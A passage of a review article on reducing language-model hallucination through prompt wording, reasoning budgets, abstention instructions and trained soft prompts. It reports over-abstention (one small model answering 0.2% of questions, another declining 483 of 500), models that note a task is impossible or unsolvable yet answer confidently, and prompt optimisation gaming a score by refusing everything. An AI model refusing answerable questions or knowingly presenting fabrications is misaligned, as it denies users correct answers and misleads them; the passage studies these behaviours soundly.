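Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, report a much larger effect for computer code. They wrote 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil, because the task is mathematically impossible or the request names something that does not exist, such as an invented software package. They gave these to 17 open models with 6.7 to 671 billion weights. The models wrote baseless code in 54% of cases and refused in 31%. The models also wrongly refused only one of 1,547 requests that could be fulfilled.

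Each request came in one of ten framings. The hallucination rate was 64% when the request was for a short example for internal documentation, 44% when it was a casual "quick question" and 43% when the user was learning the programming language. The rate for the documentation framing was 21 percentage points higher than for the other two (95% confidence interval 8 to 34). Rates for framings with a deadline or a request from a boss fell in between. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models fabricate more when a request sounds like routine, approved work than when it sounds like an open question.

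This evidence is weaker than the interval makes it look. Each request had only one framing, so the groups contain different tasks, with 21 to 32 requests each. Dasu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is therefore observational, and they checked that the framings stayed in the same order when they adjusted for task type. But they also compared the highest of ten groups with the two lowest, and given the groups' margins of error, a gap of roughly 15 points would be normal even if framing had no effect. The three framings that ask how to do something had the three lowest rates, which supports their explanation. Testing every request in all ten framings would settle the question.

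Dasu and colleagues also found that differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, while differences between models explained only 15%. The 34% includes the effect of the task itself, so it doesn't measure the effect of wording alone. Models fabricated code for 94% of requests that named an invented JavaScript package, but for only 14% of those that misspelled the name of a real package. That difference is much larger than any difference between framings.

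### Where wording matters

Wording had larger effects when the prompt contained a false premise or a source that conflicted with the model's expectations. The model could then do better by rejecting the premise or following the source, without recalling another fact, whereas naming a paper's authors required it to produce particular names. This pattern fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that rephrasing factual questions had no significant effect on average.

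The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies also differ in their scoring and in the strength of their instructions. Phare and the code study counted refusals as good answers, but the authorship study did not. "Disregard your background knowledge" is a more definite order than a request for care. There is no experiment that gives the same instructions to the same models on both kinds of task.

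Even when a request has a false premise, the wording of the instructions can help only if the model has some evidence against that premise. The five largest models in the code study still invented code for 85% of the requests that named nonexistent JavaScript or Rust packages. Refusing would have required the information that these packages did not exist, which an instruction can include only if someone checks the registry first.

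In about 19% of the hallucinations, however, the model warned that the task might be impossible or the package might not exist, and then wrote the code anyway. An instruction to stop in such cases could prevent these errors, but in two thirds of the hallucinations the model gave no warning at all. Dasu and colleagues propose asking whether a task is feasible before asking for the code. The 19% is approximate, because the model judge agreed with human labels on only 67% of such descriptions of behaviour.

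### Step-by-step instructions and blame for errors

Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, report that the instruction "Think step by step" works well against hallucination. They tested five open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, with five types of prompt. The average hallucination rate was 18.1% with step-by-step prompts and 38.3% with vague ones.

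The published examples make this difference hard to interpret. The vague prompt, "Can you tell me more about the Swiss capital, which I think is Geneva?", contains a false claim. The step-by-step prompt works through the question and ends with the answer, "The capital is Bern". If the other prompts were similar, the experiment compared a misleading prompt with one that gave the answer away, and the 20-point difference is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues provide better evidence, because they measured gains in recall when models could reason first.

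Anh-Hoang and colleagues also wanted to determine whether a model's errors come from the prompt or from the model. They define prompt sensitivity as the average distance between a model's hallucination rate under each prompt and its overall mean:

(1/n) × Σ |Hᵢ − H̄|,

where Hᵢ is the rate under prompt i, H̄ is the mean and n is the number of prompts. Model variability is the same calculation across models for a fixed prompt. High sensitivity with low variability is supposed to mean that the prompt is to blame, and the reverse that the model is.

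These measures have several problems:

- Model variability, as defined, has one value for each prompt, but the results give one for each model. If the reported value is a model's distance from the average of the others, an unusually accurate model would also score high. DeepSeek 67B had the lowest hallucination rate of the five and the highest variability, and so received the label "model-dominant".
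- The boundary between "high" and "low" is the median of the five models. Some models will therefore nearly always count as highly sensitive, even if wording hardly affects any of them.
- Mistral 7B falls just below both medians (0.078 against 0.079, and 0.053 against 0.057). By the stated rule its errors should be unclassified, but the label it received is "mixed-origin", which requires two high scores.

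Anh-Hoang and colleagues' underlying idea, that an error is due to the prompt if it disappears under a clearer one, is also doubtful. Llama 2 credited Marie Curie with inventing penicillin under a plain prompt and answered correctly under a step-by-step prompt. But the model's recall may have been unreliable, and since the answers were sampled with some randomness, repeating the same prompt might also have fixed the error. Phare's results are another reason for doubt, because a single sensitivity score can't describe a model that reacts to requests for brevity but not to a confident tone.

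### Reasoning budgets

Many newer models have a setting, the reasoning budget, for how much text they may generate as reasoning before they reply. A larger budget gives the model room for intermediate steps, as "think step by step" does, though the budget is not an instruction. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) tested budgets on grounded tasks in which a program computes the right answer: small simulated rooms with objects and doors, chess positions, and records of work in a computer terminal. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers without reasoning and with a medium budget.

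| | Rooms | Chess | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | not reported → 5.0 | 48.3 → 0.3 | 13.6 → 5.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.2 → 7.7 | 39.7 → 19.8 | 20.8 → 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9 → 6.4 | 33.3 → 24.7 | not reported → 15.7 |

Reasoning helped a great deal in chess and somewhat in the terminal tasks, but not in the simulated rooms. There it improved answers about what was visible but worsened answers about what would happen next, where Sonnet's error rate rose from 19.7% to 24.0%. Liu and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent intermediate events. In the terminal tasks, GPT-5.5 was worse at recognising that a question had no determinable answer with most reasoning budgets than with no reasoning.

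The gains in chess probably overstate the value of reasoning itself, because models without a reasoning budget normally had only 256 tokens for their answer, while the others had about 16,000 for reasoning alone. A step-by-step instruction can't help much under such a tight limit. A developer who asks for very short answers to save money may likewise lose the benefit of reasoning, unless the model reasons separately before replying.

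The simulated rooms also show that adding correct information to a prompt can lead to more wrong answers. In one puzzle, a notice board accurately stated a rule about how the room worked. Claude Opus 4.6 answered wrongly 42.0% of the time with the notice and 28.4% without it. Prompt writers therefore have reason to test whether an added explanation reduces errors.

### Expert personas and automatic search

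The authorship experiment gives little support for the popular advice to tell a model that it is an expert. DeepSeek-R1's main error rate was 0.3 points higher with the expert persona than with the original prompt, and the share of invented names among its answers rose from 83.5% to 84.5%. These differences are too small to be a reason to avoid personas. Phare's neutral and brief instructions both included an "expert at answering questions" persona, so its main comparison doesn't measure the persona's effect.

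In automatic prompt optimisation, a program generates many candidate prompts, scores each on a set of questions with known answers and keeps the best, often after several rounds of small changes. This takes less human effort than trial and error, but the winner's score is partly luck, as it is when comparing the highest and lowest of ten framings. Suppose that 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 50% and that the program tests them on the same 200 questions. If their results were independent, the winner would score about 57% on average. The exaggeration is smaller when the prompts mostly succeed on the same questions, but it disappears only when the developer tests the winning prompt on new questions.

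The program will also exploit any flaw in the score. If the score is the hallucination rate over all responses, a prompt that makes the model refuse every question will get the best possible score.

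## Experiments that let the model decline to answer

The simplest instruction against hallucination is "say you don't know if you are unsure". It gives the model no new facts, so its value depends on which answers the model then withholds. Suppose a model that answers all of 100 questions gets 40 right and 60 wrong, and two different instructions each halve its hallucination rate.

| | No instruction | Good judgement | Blanket caution |
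|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 36 | 20 |
| Wrong | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Abstained | 0 | 34 | 50 |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Conditional accuracy | 40% | 55% | 40% |
| Share of wrong answers withheld | – | 50% | 50% |
| Share of right answers withheld | – | 10% | 50% |

Blanket caution does no better than tossing a coin to decide whether to answer each question. It removes more wrong answers (30) than right ones (20) only because the model had more wrong answers to begin with. Testing whether the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones requires comparing the shares in the last two rows.

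Under the penalty score introduced earlier, the instruction is worth using when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds the number of right answers lost divided by the number of wrong answers removed. That threshold is 4/30, or 0.13 points, with good judgement and 20/30, or 0.67 points, with blanket caution.

### The plain "I don't know" instruction

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the plain instruction on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. Whenever the model declined to answer, the researchers made it give its best guess, which showed what it would have answered.

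Their figures imply that the instruction cut GPT-5 mini's wrong answers from about 52 to 6 per 100 questions, and its right answers from 45 to 23. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrong answers fell from 44 to 23 and right ones from 56 to 48. Both models withheld a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, 88% against 53% for GPT-5 mini and 47% against 16% for Gemini. The instruction raises the score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.5 points for GPT-5 mini, or 0.4 for Gemini.

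The third model, Llama 3 8B, answered only 0.2% of the questions under the same instruction. Developers therefore can't predict how cautious the instruction will make a given model without testing it.

### Questions that have no answer

Every PopQA question has an answer, so a model that abstains may withhold a correct one. That risk disappears when a question has no definite answer, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg/kg when its weight isn't stated. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave 20 models more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some have unknown, outdated or subjective answers, while others rest on a false premise, leave out necessary context or don't make clear what the user wants.

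The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. Asking for the missing information or correcting the premise also counts as abstaining. Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average recall, 71%, and GPT-4o had 69%. Size made little difference. Llama 3.1 had 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion. The models rarely abstained on the answerable questions in the same datasets. The percentages are approximate, because the model judge missed about a sixth of the abstentions that human annotators found in a sample.

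Kirichenko and colleagues then added a long system prompt, a set of standing instructions given to the model before the user's question. The model was to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient, and to ask for clarification when a question was nonsensical, underspecified or based on a wrong assumption. Recall rose for both ordinary and reasoning models, without a significant increase in needless abstentions. This is good evidence that such a prompt is useful, but the prompt describes the same kinds of question that the benchmark contains, so it may help less with problems that its writer did not foresee.

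Training models to reason at length had the opposite effect. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Recall fell from 66% for Llama 3.3 70B to 46% for its reasoning version, DeepSeek R1 Distill, and from 71% for Qwen 2.5 32B to 43% for its reasoning version, s1.1. The average drop was 24 percentage points, while average accuracy on answerable questions rose by only three to five points.

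One question was about the speed of the top of a sliding ladder, but it omitted the ladder's length. In its reasoning text, s1.1 mentioned the omission and tried several possible lengths, but its final answer was a confident 6√2. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models often detect that a problem is unsolvable without saying so in their replies. OpenAI's o1 did better than some other reasoning models, with a recall of 66%. These models are now old, and developers may have trained newer ones to abstain.

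### Stated penalties and confidence targets

Stating a confidence target in the prompt should let the user choose how cautious the model is. Under the rule derived earlier, the model answers only when its chance of being right exceeds the target. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai and colleagues appended this rule to every SimpleQA question and tested four leading models of late 2025.

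They also tried an agreement check, in which the model answers twice, another call judges whether the answers agree, and the system abstains if they do not. The table gives the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the score when an error subtracts one point and the target is 50%.

| | Neither | Rule stated | Agreement check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
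| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, and the agreement check helped at least about as much, though it needs three calls. For GPT-5, the check alone removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions. The models abstained more as the target rose, but not enough. At targets of 75% and 90%, where a wrong answer loses 3 and 9 points respectively, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

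The results also suggest that Claude tended to withhold the answers it was more likely to get wrong. Without the rule, it answered 37% of the questions correctly and 30% wrongly, and abstained on about a third. When Kalai and colleagues told it never to abstain, its accuracy rose to 46%. If its other answers stayed the same, it got about 27% of the previously withheld questions right, compared with 55% of those it had chosen to answer.

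The prompt in such experiments both offers the model a way to abstain and sets a target. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effects of the two, using twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At a target of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. They abstained on 91% after Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". With that line, raising the target from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points.

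For up to 40% of the questions, depending on the version, a model declined to answer at one target but answered at a higher one, which is inconsistent with any fixed estimate of confidence. Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so that they only had to compare it with the target. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following it exactly.

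These small models withheld many answers that would have been right. With the extra line and a target of 50%, they answered about 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right. Moon's figures imply that if they had answered the rest too, they would have got about 45% of those right, for about 47% overall.

A cutoff applied outside the model did much better at this target. Moon asked each model in a fresh chat whether its answer was correct, converted the probability it gave to "yes" into an estimate of how likely the answer was to be right, and accepted the answer only if that estimate exceeded the target. The models then answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. But the conversion requires questions with known answers, and it does not always carry over to new ones. At a 75% target, the cutoff calibrated on TriviaQA scored worse on PopQA than never answering.

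Other experiments agree that stated stakes have an unreliable effect:

- *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) varied the points for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. According to Moon's summary, leading models refused more as the penalty grew but still departed from the best policy. They chose better when the experimenters split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score.
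- *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) had models state their confidence and then decide whether to answer. As the penalty rose, they kept answering despite low stated confidence, and an added instruction to use that confidence changed almost nothing.
- *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 leading models penalties of up to 100 points, which should stop a model from answering unless it is more than 99% sure. Moon reports that the penalties changed abstention only partly.
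- In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt that worked on GPT-4o made Gemma 3 27B abstain on fewer than 5% of questions at targets below 80%. The experimenters had to generate 20 paraphrases to find one that worked well.

Zong and colleagues report better results from a prompt that states payoffs, asks for a confidence score and lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its wrong answers and only 19% of its right ones, so it separated wrong answers from right ones better than with the plain "I don't know" instruction. Keeping the same number of GPT-5 mini's answers, but choosing those with the highest stated confidence, worked slightly better still, although the combined prompt did better on the other two models.

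GPT-5 mini was better at choosing which questions to answer, but it did not follow the scoring rule in the prompt. The rule gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, so the model should have answered only when it was more than 70% confident. Of the answers it gave, 64.5% were right. It averaged about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 it would have scored by always abstaining. With the plain instruction, which didn't mention scoring, its responses would have averaged 0.45 under the same rule.

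### AA-Omniscience

Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers show how leading models choose between answering and declining when they all get the same instruction. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built one such benchmark, *AA-Omniscience*. They used an automated system based on GPT-5 to produce 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Each model must answer from memory, and the prompt says that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

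When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate, at 39%, but their errors cancelled out that advantage. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the score has a weakness, since a model that refused every question would have come fourth.

Scores have since risen sharply. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46. Fable has the highest accuracy, 68%, and its score implies that it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini's published figures imply that it answers about 59% correctly and only 5% wrongly. Fable would outscore Gemini only if the penalty for an error were less than about half a point.

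Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate differently, as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct. Gemini's rate is 11% and Fable's is about 69%, although Fable gets only 22 questions in 100 wrong. A model can also get a low rate by declining most questions, whether or not it knows the answers. On an earlier leaderboard, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, probably because it declined almost everything.

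Every model received the same instruction, so differences in prompting cannot explain the differences in score. Results for two Gemini models suggest that training is a cause. On the original version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis reported similar accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro (56%) and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro (55%), but scores of 16 and 33. The newer model answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, compared with 40% for the older one, and lost almost no right answers. No prompt-only experiment described here achieved such a favourable trade-off between wrong answers avoided and right answers lost. However, Google may have changed more than the training, and the comparison does not show what either model would do without the instruction.

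Training does not always make a model decline to answer reliably. Moon trained a small model, OLMo 3 7B, to follow confidence targets, using examples at 50% and 90%. At a target of 75%, the model answered 1% of questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, it answered more than 93%. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored higher at the 75% target than it would have by always abstaining.

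### Over-abstention and unreliable confidence

The main objection to asking for abstention is that users lose correct answers without knowing which ones. GPT-5 mini lost half of its right answers under the plain instruction, and one of Moon's models declined 483 of 500 questions, of which it would have got about a third right. Models can abstain too often even when the target is lenient. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions in one experiment with a target of only 10%, although a random guess among the four options would have had a 25% chance of being right.

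A second objection is that a model's stated confidence may not guide these decisions well. Moon's models gave nearly all their answers very high confidence, and they were only about six percentage points more likely to answer when their stated confidence was above the target. Asking for a confidence score may still help to rank answers, as it did for Zong and colleagues, but a stated "90%" does not mean that nine in ten such answers are right.

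Supporters can reply that in some uses, avoiding errors matters enough to justify losing many right answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. With a penalty of three points per error, the plain instruction raises GPT-5 mini's score on PopQA from about −110 to +4 per 100 questions, even though the model gives fewer right answers. With a penalty of nine points, the score is still about −35, so the model should not answer such questions from memory at all.

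Declining to answer also does less harm when something useful follows. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with modest knowledge but few false answers may suit systems that pass difficult questions to a search tool. There, a needless "I don't know" leads to a search and a short delay, while a confident error reaches the user unchecked.

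## Training studies of soft prompts

Anyone who writes an instruction such as "say you don't know if you are unsure" is guessing how the model will respond. The guess was badly wrong for the small Llama model, which answered only 0.2% of the questions when given this instruction. Prompt tuning instead trains the prompt on examples.

There is little direct evidence on whether training soft prompts reduces hallucination. Two studies, from 2023 and 2026, trained them for that purpose and measured the hallucination rate. They cover four open models with 8 to 13 billion weights, and neither compares soft prompts with self-refinement or retrieval. Other studies measured accuracy, or how well a model recognises its own errors.

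### How the training works

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, introduced the standard method. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The model splits the question into n tokens and looks up the vector for each one in a table, which gives a matrix with n rows.
2. The program places p extra rows, the soft prompt P, above that matrix. At the start of training, these rows can be random numbers or copies of the vectors for real words.
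3. The model processes all p + n rows as it would any text and assigns a probability to each token of the desired answer. The loss is the negative log-probability of the answer, as before: 2.30 for a one-token answer with a probability of 0.1, and 0.69 at a probability of 0.5.
4. The program works backwards through the network and calculates how the loss would change if each number in P were slightly larger. These rates of change form the gradient.
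5. The program moves every number in P a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The model's weights take part in the calculation but keep their values.

The method needs vectors because gradient descent makes slight changes, and there is no way to change the word "careful" slightly.

Lester and colleagues normally trained soft prompts of 100 vectors for 30,000 steps, with 32 examples per step. On eight language-understanding tasks, prompt tuning did as well as training the whole model when the model had 11 billion weights, but it did worse when the model was smaller. Lengthening the soft prompt beyond 20 vectors helped only slightly.

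They also found the real words closest to each trained vector. The words closest to a single vector had similar meanings, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the sequences as a whole made little sense. A developer therefore can't read a soft prompt to find out what it makes the model do, and has to test it. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) lists this difficulty of interpretation as a current weakness of the method, along with unstable training, sensitivity to the starting values and poorer results on small models.

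Prefix-tuning trains values at every layer, not only at the input. These values number about 0.1% of the model's weights, compared with less than 0.01% for prompt tuning in most models. *Prefix-Tuning* reports that training the values directly was unstable, so a large helper network generated them during training and could be discarded afterwards.

### SynTra: training on lists of names

Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023) present SynTra, a method for grounded tasks, in *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*. Training a model against hallucination requires a program to score its output thousands of times, but checking a summary for invented details is slow and expensive. Jones and colleagues therefore trained on a made-up task in which a program can detect invented details immediately.

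The prompt contains a list of 100 random names, and the model must give the first five whose first name starts with a certain letter, in the order of the list. Only one answer is correct, and any name not on the list is a hallucination. The two models, Orca and Vicuna, both derive from Llama and have 13 billion weights. They gave the exact answer less than 1% of the time, and more than 83% of their answers included a name that was not on the list.

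Jones and colleagues inserted ten trained vectors of 5,120 numbers each after the system message. This is prompt tuning by the usual definition, because the vectors enter only at the input, though they call it prefix-tuning. The training raised the probability of the one correct answer to each names question.

A second loss, weighted equally with the first, discouraged other changes to the model's output. On 50,000 prompts made from Wikipedia passages and questions about them, it penalised any difference between the model's word probabilities with and without the soft prompt, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

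The second loss matters because training on one narrow task can teach a model habits that hurt it on other tasks. Correct answers to the names task never contain a line break, so a model can learn to avoid line breaks altogether, which is a problem when it has to write a clinical note with four headings. When Vicuna's soft prompt was trained on names alone, the rate of line breaks in its clinical notes fell from 83.1% to 28.5%, and its hallucination rate on them rose from 50.2% to 83.1%. With the second loss, the line-break rate was 57.0% and the hallucination rate was 42.3%.

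Jones and colleagues then tested the soft prompts, without further training, on 1,000 search questions with ten retrieved passages each, 852 questions about meeting transcripts, and 207 doctor-patient conversations that the model had to turn into clinical notes. GPT-4 judged whether the source supported everything in each answer. The table shows the hallucination rates. All trained versions in it used both losses.

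| | Search answers | Meeting summaries | Clinical notes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca, untrained | 12.2% | 18.1% | 47.0% | 25.8% |
| Orca, soft prompt | 10.5% | 15.8% | 28.6% | 18.3% |
| Orca, all weights trained | 19.6% | 28.0% | 47.0% | 31.5% |
| Vicuna, untrained | 26.2% | 31.4% | 50.2% | 35.9% |
| Vicuna, soft prompt | 24.6% | 33.3% | 42.3% | 33.4% |
| Vicuna, all weights trained | 21.1% | 29.4% | 50.5% | 33.7% |

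It is surprising that training on copying names from a list helped at all with clinical notes. The result fits the theory that a soft prompt can bring out a skill the model already has, since sticking to a source requires no new facts. The untrained models already had a system message describing "a helpful, honest, and conservative AI system" that used only the provided context, so the soft prompt improved on a written instruction to be careful.

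### Where SynTra's gains came from

Most of Orca's improvement came from the clinical notes, which were the smallest of the three sets but counted for a third of the average. If every answer counts equally, Orca's hallucination rate fell from about 18.1% to 14.5%, and Vicuna's from about 30.8% to 30.0%. The changes on the other two tasks, and Vicuna's change on clinical notes, were less than twice their margins of error. According to the paper's text, hallucination fell for every task and model, but Vicuna's rate on meeting summaries rose by 1.9 points.

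A model can also hallucinate less by writing less. To check for this, Jones and colleagues used a program that recognises medical terms and quantities, and counted how many of those in each clinical note were supported, meaning that they also appeared in the conversation. Orca's notes lost an average of 1.9 unsupported details (from 9.9 to 8.0) but only 0.3 supported ones (from 17.2 to 16.9). Vicuna's lost 3.1 unsupported details and 2.6 supported ones, so shorter notes account for much of its smaller improvement. The counts are rough, because the program sometimes mistakes part of a word for a medical term, such as "rib" in "prescribe".

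The measured hallucination rates depend heavily on the judge. With a prompt from earlier research, GPT-4 gave rates below 3%, which Jones and colleagues considered far too low, so they switched to a stricter prompt that they could not publish. The comparison between models with and without the soft prompt is still informative because the same judge graded both, but 18.3% is not a reliable estimate of the true share of answers with an invented detail.

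Training all of Orca's weights on the same data raised its average hallucination rate to 31.5%, even though this kind of training did better on the names task. Jones and colleagues suspect that a model with billions of trainable weights picks up more accidental features of the training task, such as the missing line breaks. Lester and colleagues also found that soft prompts sometimes did better than full training when the test material differed from the training material. After training on questions about Wikipedia passages, their soft prompt scored 66.8 on questions about textbooks, compared with 54.3 for a model with all its weights trained, but it scored slightly lower than that model on questions about films.

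However, the comparison favoured the soft prompt, because Jones and colleagues chose its length and learning rate by testing several options on Orca but copied the settings for training all the weights from another project. For Vicuna, the two methods had nearly the same average, and training all the weights did better on two of the three tasks. The result is better evidence that narrow training data is risky than that soft prompts are safer.

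### RCSP: three kinds of answers in one loss

Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lightweight Reliability*, used a soft prompt for the harder case of closed-book questions. Their method, Responsible Contrastive Soft Prompting (RCSP), trains on questions that come with a correct answer f and a plausible false one h. There is also an abstention a, such as "I don't know". If CE(y) is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in answer y, the main loss is

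(1 − μ) CE(a) + μ CE(f) − λ CE(h) + β KL.

The first two terms make the abstention and the correct answer more probable, in proportions set by μ. The third has a minus sign, so the loss falls as the false answer becomes less probable. The loss can fall this way without limit, which could ruin the model's output. The last term counteracts this by penalising departures from the untrained model's probabilities, as the second loss in SynTra does.

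For Gemma 3 12B, μ starts at 0.4, which gives the abstention more weight than the fact, and rises to 0.9 over the first 60% of training. This schedule is meant to teach the model first to abstain and then to answer. A second loss uses 27,000 ordinary trivia questions with their correct answers to preserve the model's ability to answer.

The loss does not depend on what the model knows. At any point in training, every question with a false answer attached has the same mix of targets, whether or not the model could have answered it correctly. The training can therefore change how often the model abstains, but it does not directly teach the model which answers to withhold.

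The soft prompt had 40 vectors for Gemma and 128 for Llama 3.1 8B. Siddiqui and colleagues report training about 1.16 million parameters for Gemma, although its 40 vectors contain only 153,600. The reported total exactly matches a design in which a small helper network generates the vectors.

They tested both models on five sets of questions, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. One baseline added the sentence "Reply 'I don't know' if you don't know the answer". Each cell of the table gives the percentages of hallucinated, abstaining and correct answers, in that order.

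| | Untrained | "I don't know" instruction | RCSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, HaluEval | 58.0 / 4.0 / 38.0 | 54.7 / 9.3 / 36.0 | 55.0 / 6.0 / 39.0 |
| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 67.7 / 1.4 / 30.9 | 69.6 / 7.4 / 23.0 | 65.9 / 2.8 / 31.3 |
| Gemma, WebQuestions | 40.0 / 5.0 / 55.0 | 39.7 / 6.3 / 54.0 | 37.3 / 6.7 / 56.0 |
| Gemma, MedHallu | 62.0 / 9.0 / 29.0 | 66.7 / 6.7 / 26.7 | 57.7 / 12.7 / 29.7 |
| Gemma, SimpleQA | 87.2 / 3.8 / 9.0 | 85.0 / 6.7 / 8.3 | 86.3 / 3.3 / 10.3 |
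| Llama, HaluEval | 59.7 / 6.3 / 34.0 | 60.0 / 4.3 / 35.7 | 60.7 / 1.3 / 38.0 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 76.5 / 1.4 / 22.1 | 73.3 / 6.0 / 20.7 | 71.4 / 3.7 / 24.9 |
| Llama, WebQuestions | 52.0 / 3.0 / 45.0 | 48.0 / 6.3 / 45.7 | 41.3 / 7.0 / 51.7 |
| Llama, MedHallu | 67.3 / 10.7 / 22.0 | 47.3 / 37.3 / 15.3 | 64.3 / 16.7 / 19.0 |
| Llama, SimpleQA | 90.7 / 2.7 / 6.7 | 91.0 / 3.3 / 5.7 | 92.0 / 0.7 / 7.3 |

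Compared with the untrained model, RCSP lowered the hallucination rate in eight of the ten rows and raised accuracy in nine. The hallucination rate rose only for Llama on HaluEval and SimpleQA, where the soft prompt made the model abstain less. RCSP had the best harmonic mean of accuracy and conditional accuracy in every row except Llama's medical questions. It gave more correct answers than the written instruction in every row, but the instruction produced fewer hallucinations in five.

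### The number of answers behind the percentages

The gains look smaller when counted in answers. On the 217 TruthfulQA test questions, Gemma's wrong-answer rate fell from 67.74% to 65.90%, which means 143 wrong answers instead of 147. On net, abstentions rose by three and correct answers by one.

Siddiqui and colleagues state that they used 500 questions from each of the other sets. Every percentage would then be a multiple of 0.2, so a figure such as 54.67% could not occur. That figure fits 164 of 300, and most of the other percentages also fit 300 questions. On SimpleQA, the result for the untrained Gemma fits 500 questions and the result with RCSP fits 300, so the two may come from different sets of questions.

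If the true number is 300, RCSP removed 34 of Gemma's wrong answers on the 1,117 questions in the four sets other than SimpleQA. About 25 became abstentions and 9 became correct answers. Llama gave 45 fewer wrong answers and 31 more correct ones over all five sets, so a larger share of the change was a gain in accuracy. But 20 of those 31 came from WebQuestions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. A written prompt called Plan-and-Solve, which tells the model to make a plan and follow it, did almost as well there, with 50.3% correct and 40.7% hallucinated.

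With 300 questions per set, chance alone would often produce a difference of four points between two independent samples. Using the same questions for both versions makes a chance difference of that size less likely, but the paper reports no margins of error or repeated training runs. Siddiqui and colleagues also tested removing parts of the loss, with worrying results. On TruthfulQA, Gemma gave 155 wrong answers without the schedule for μ, 152 without the main loss and 151 without the penalties for departing from the original model. All three variants did worse than no training. Either every part of the loss is essential, or results on this small set vary by several answers from one training run to the next.

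The written instructions were also at a disadvantage. The Gemma model had only its initial training, without the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions, and the Llama model's name suggests the same. Such a model continues a text, and may treat "Reply 'I don't know'" as just another sentence. This would explain why the instruction had so little effect on most sets, although it made GPT-5 mini withhold 88% of its wrong answers in an earlier experiment. Training a soft prompt on examples can teach the model the expected form of an answer. The judge counted off-topic replies and repetitions of the question as hallucinations, so learning to answer in the right form would by itself lower the hallucination rate.

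The instruction had a large but unhelpful effect on one set, the medical questions. Llama's wrong answers fell from about 202 to 142 and its correct ones from 66 to 46, a drop of about 30% in both cases. This is the result we would expect if the instruction made Llama more cautious on all questions, not just those it would get wrong. RCSP did no better on this set, removing about nine wrong answers and nine correct ones.

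A fairer test would compare soft prompts with good written instructions on models that can follow them. *AnchorPrompt* (2026) comes closer to this, but it tests whether models that answer questions about audio recordings can resist noise and planted commands, not whether they hallucinate. On one model, Qwen2.5-Omni, a written instruction lowered accuracy in every condition because the model declined to answer more often. The soft prompt improved accuracy on undisturbed recordings in six of nine combinations of model and test, and lowered it by at most 1.2 points in the others. That suggests training can avoid some needless refusals, but the study reports results for only one written instruction, and a better one might have avoided them too.

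### ASPIRE: a soft prompt for self-evaluation

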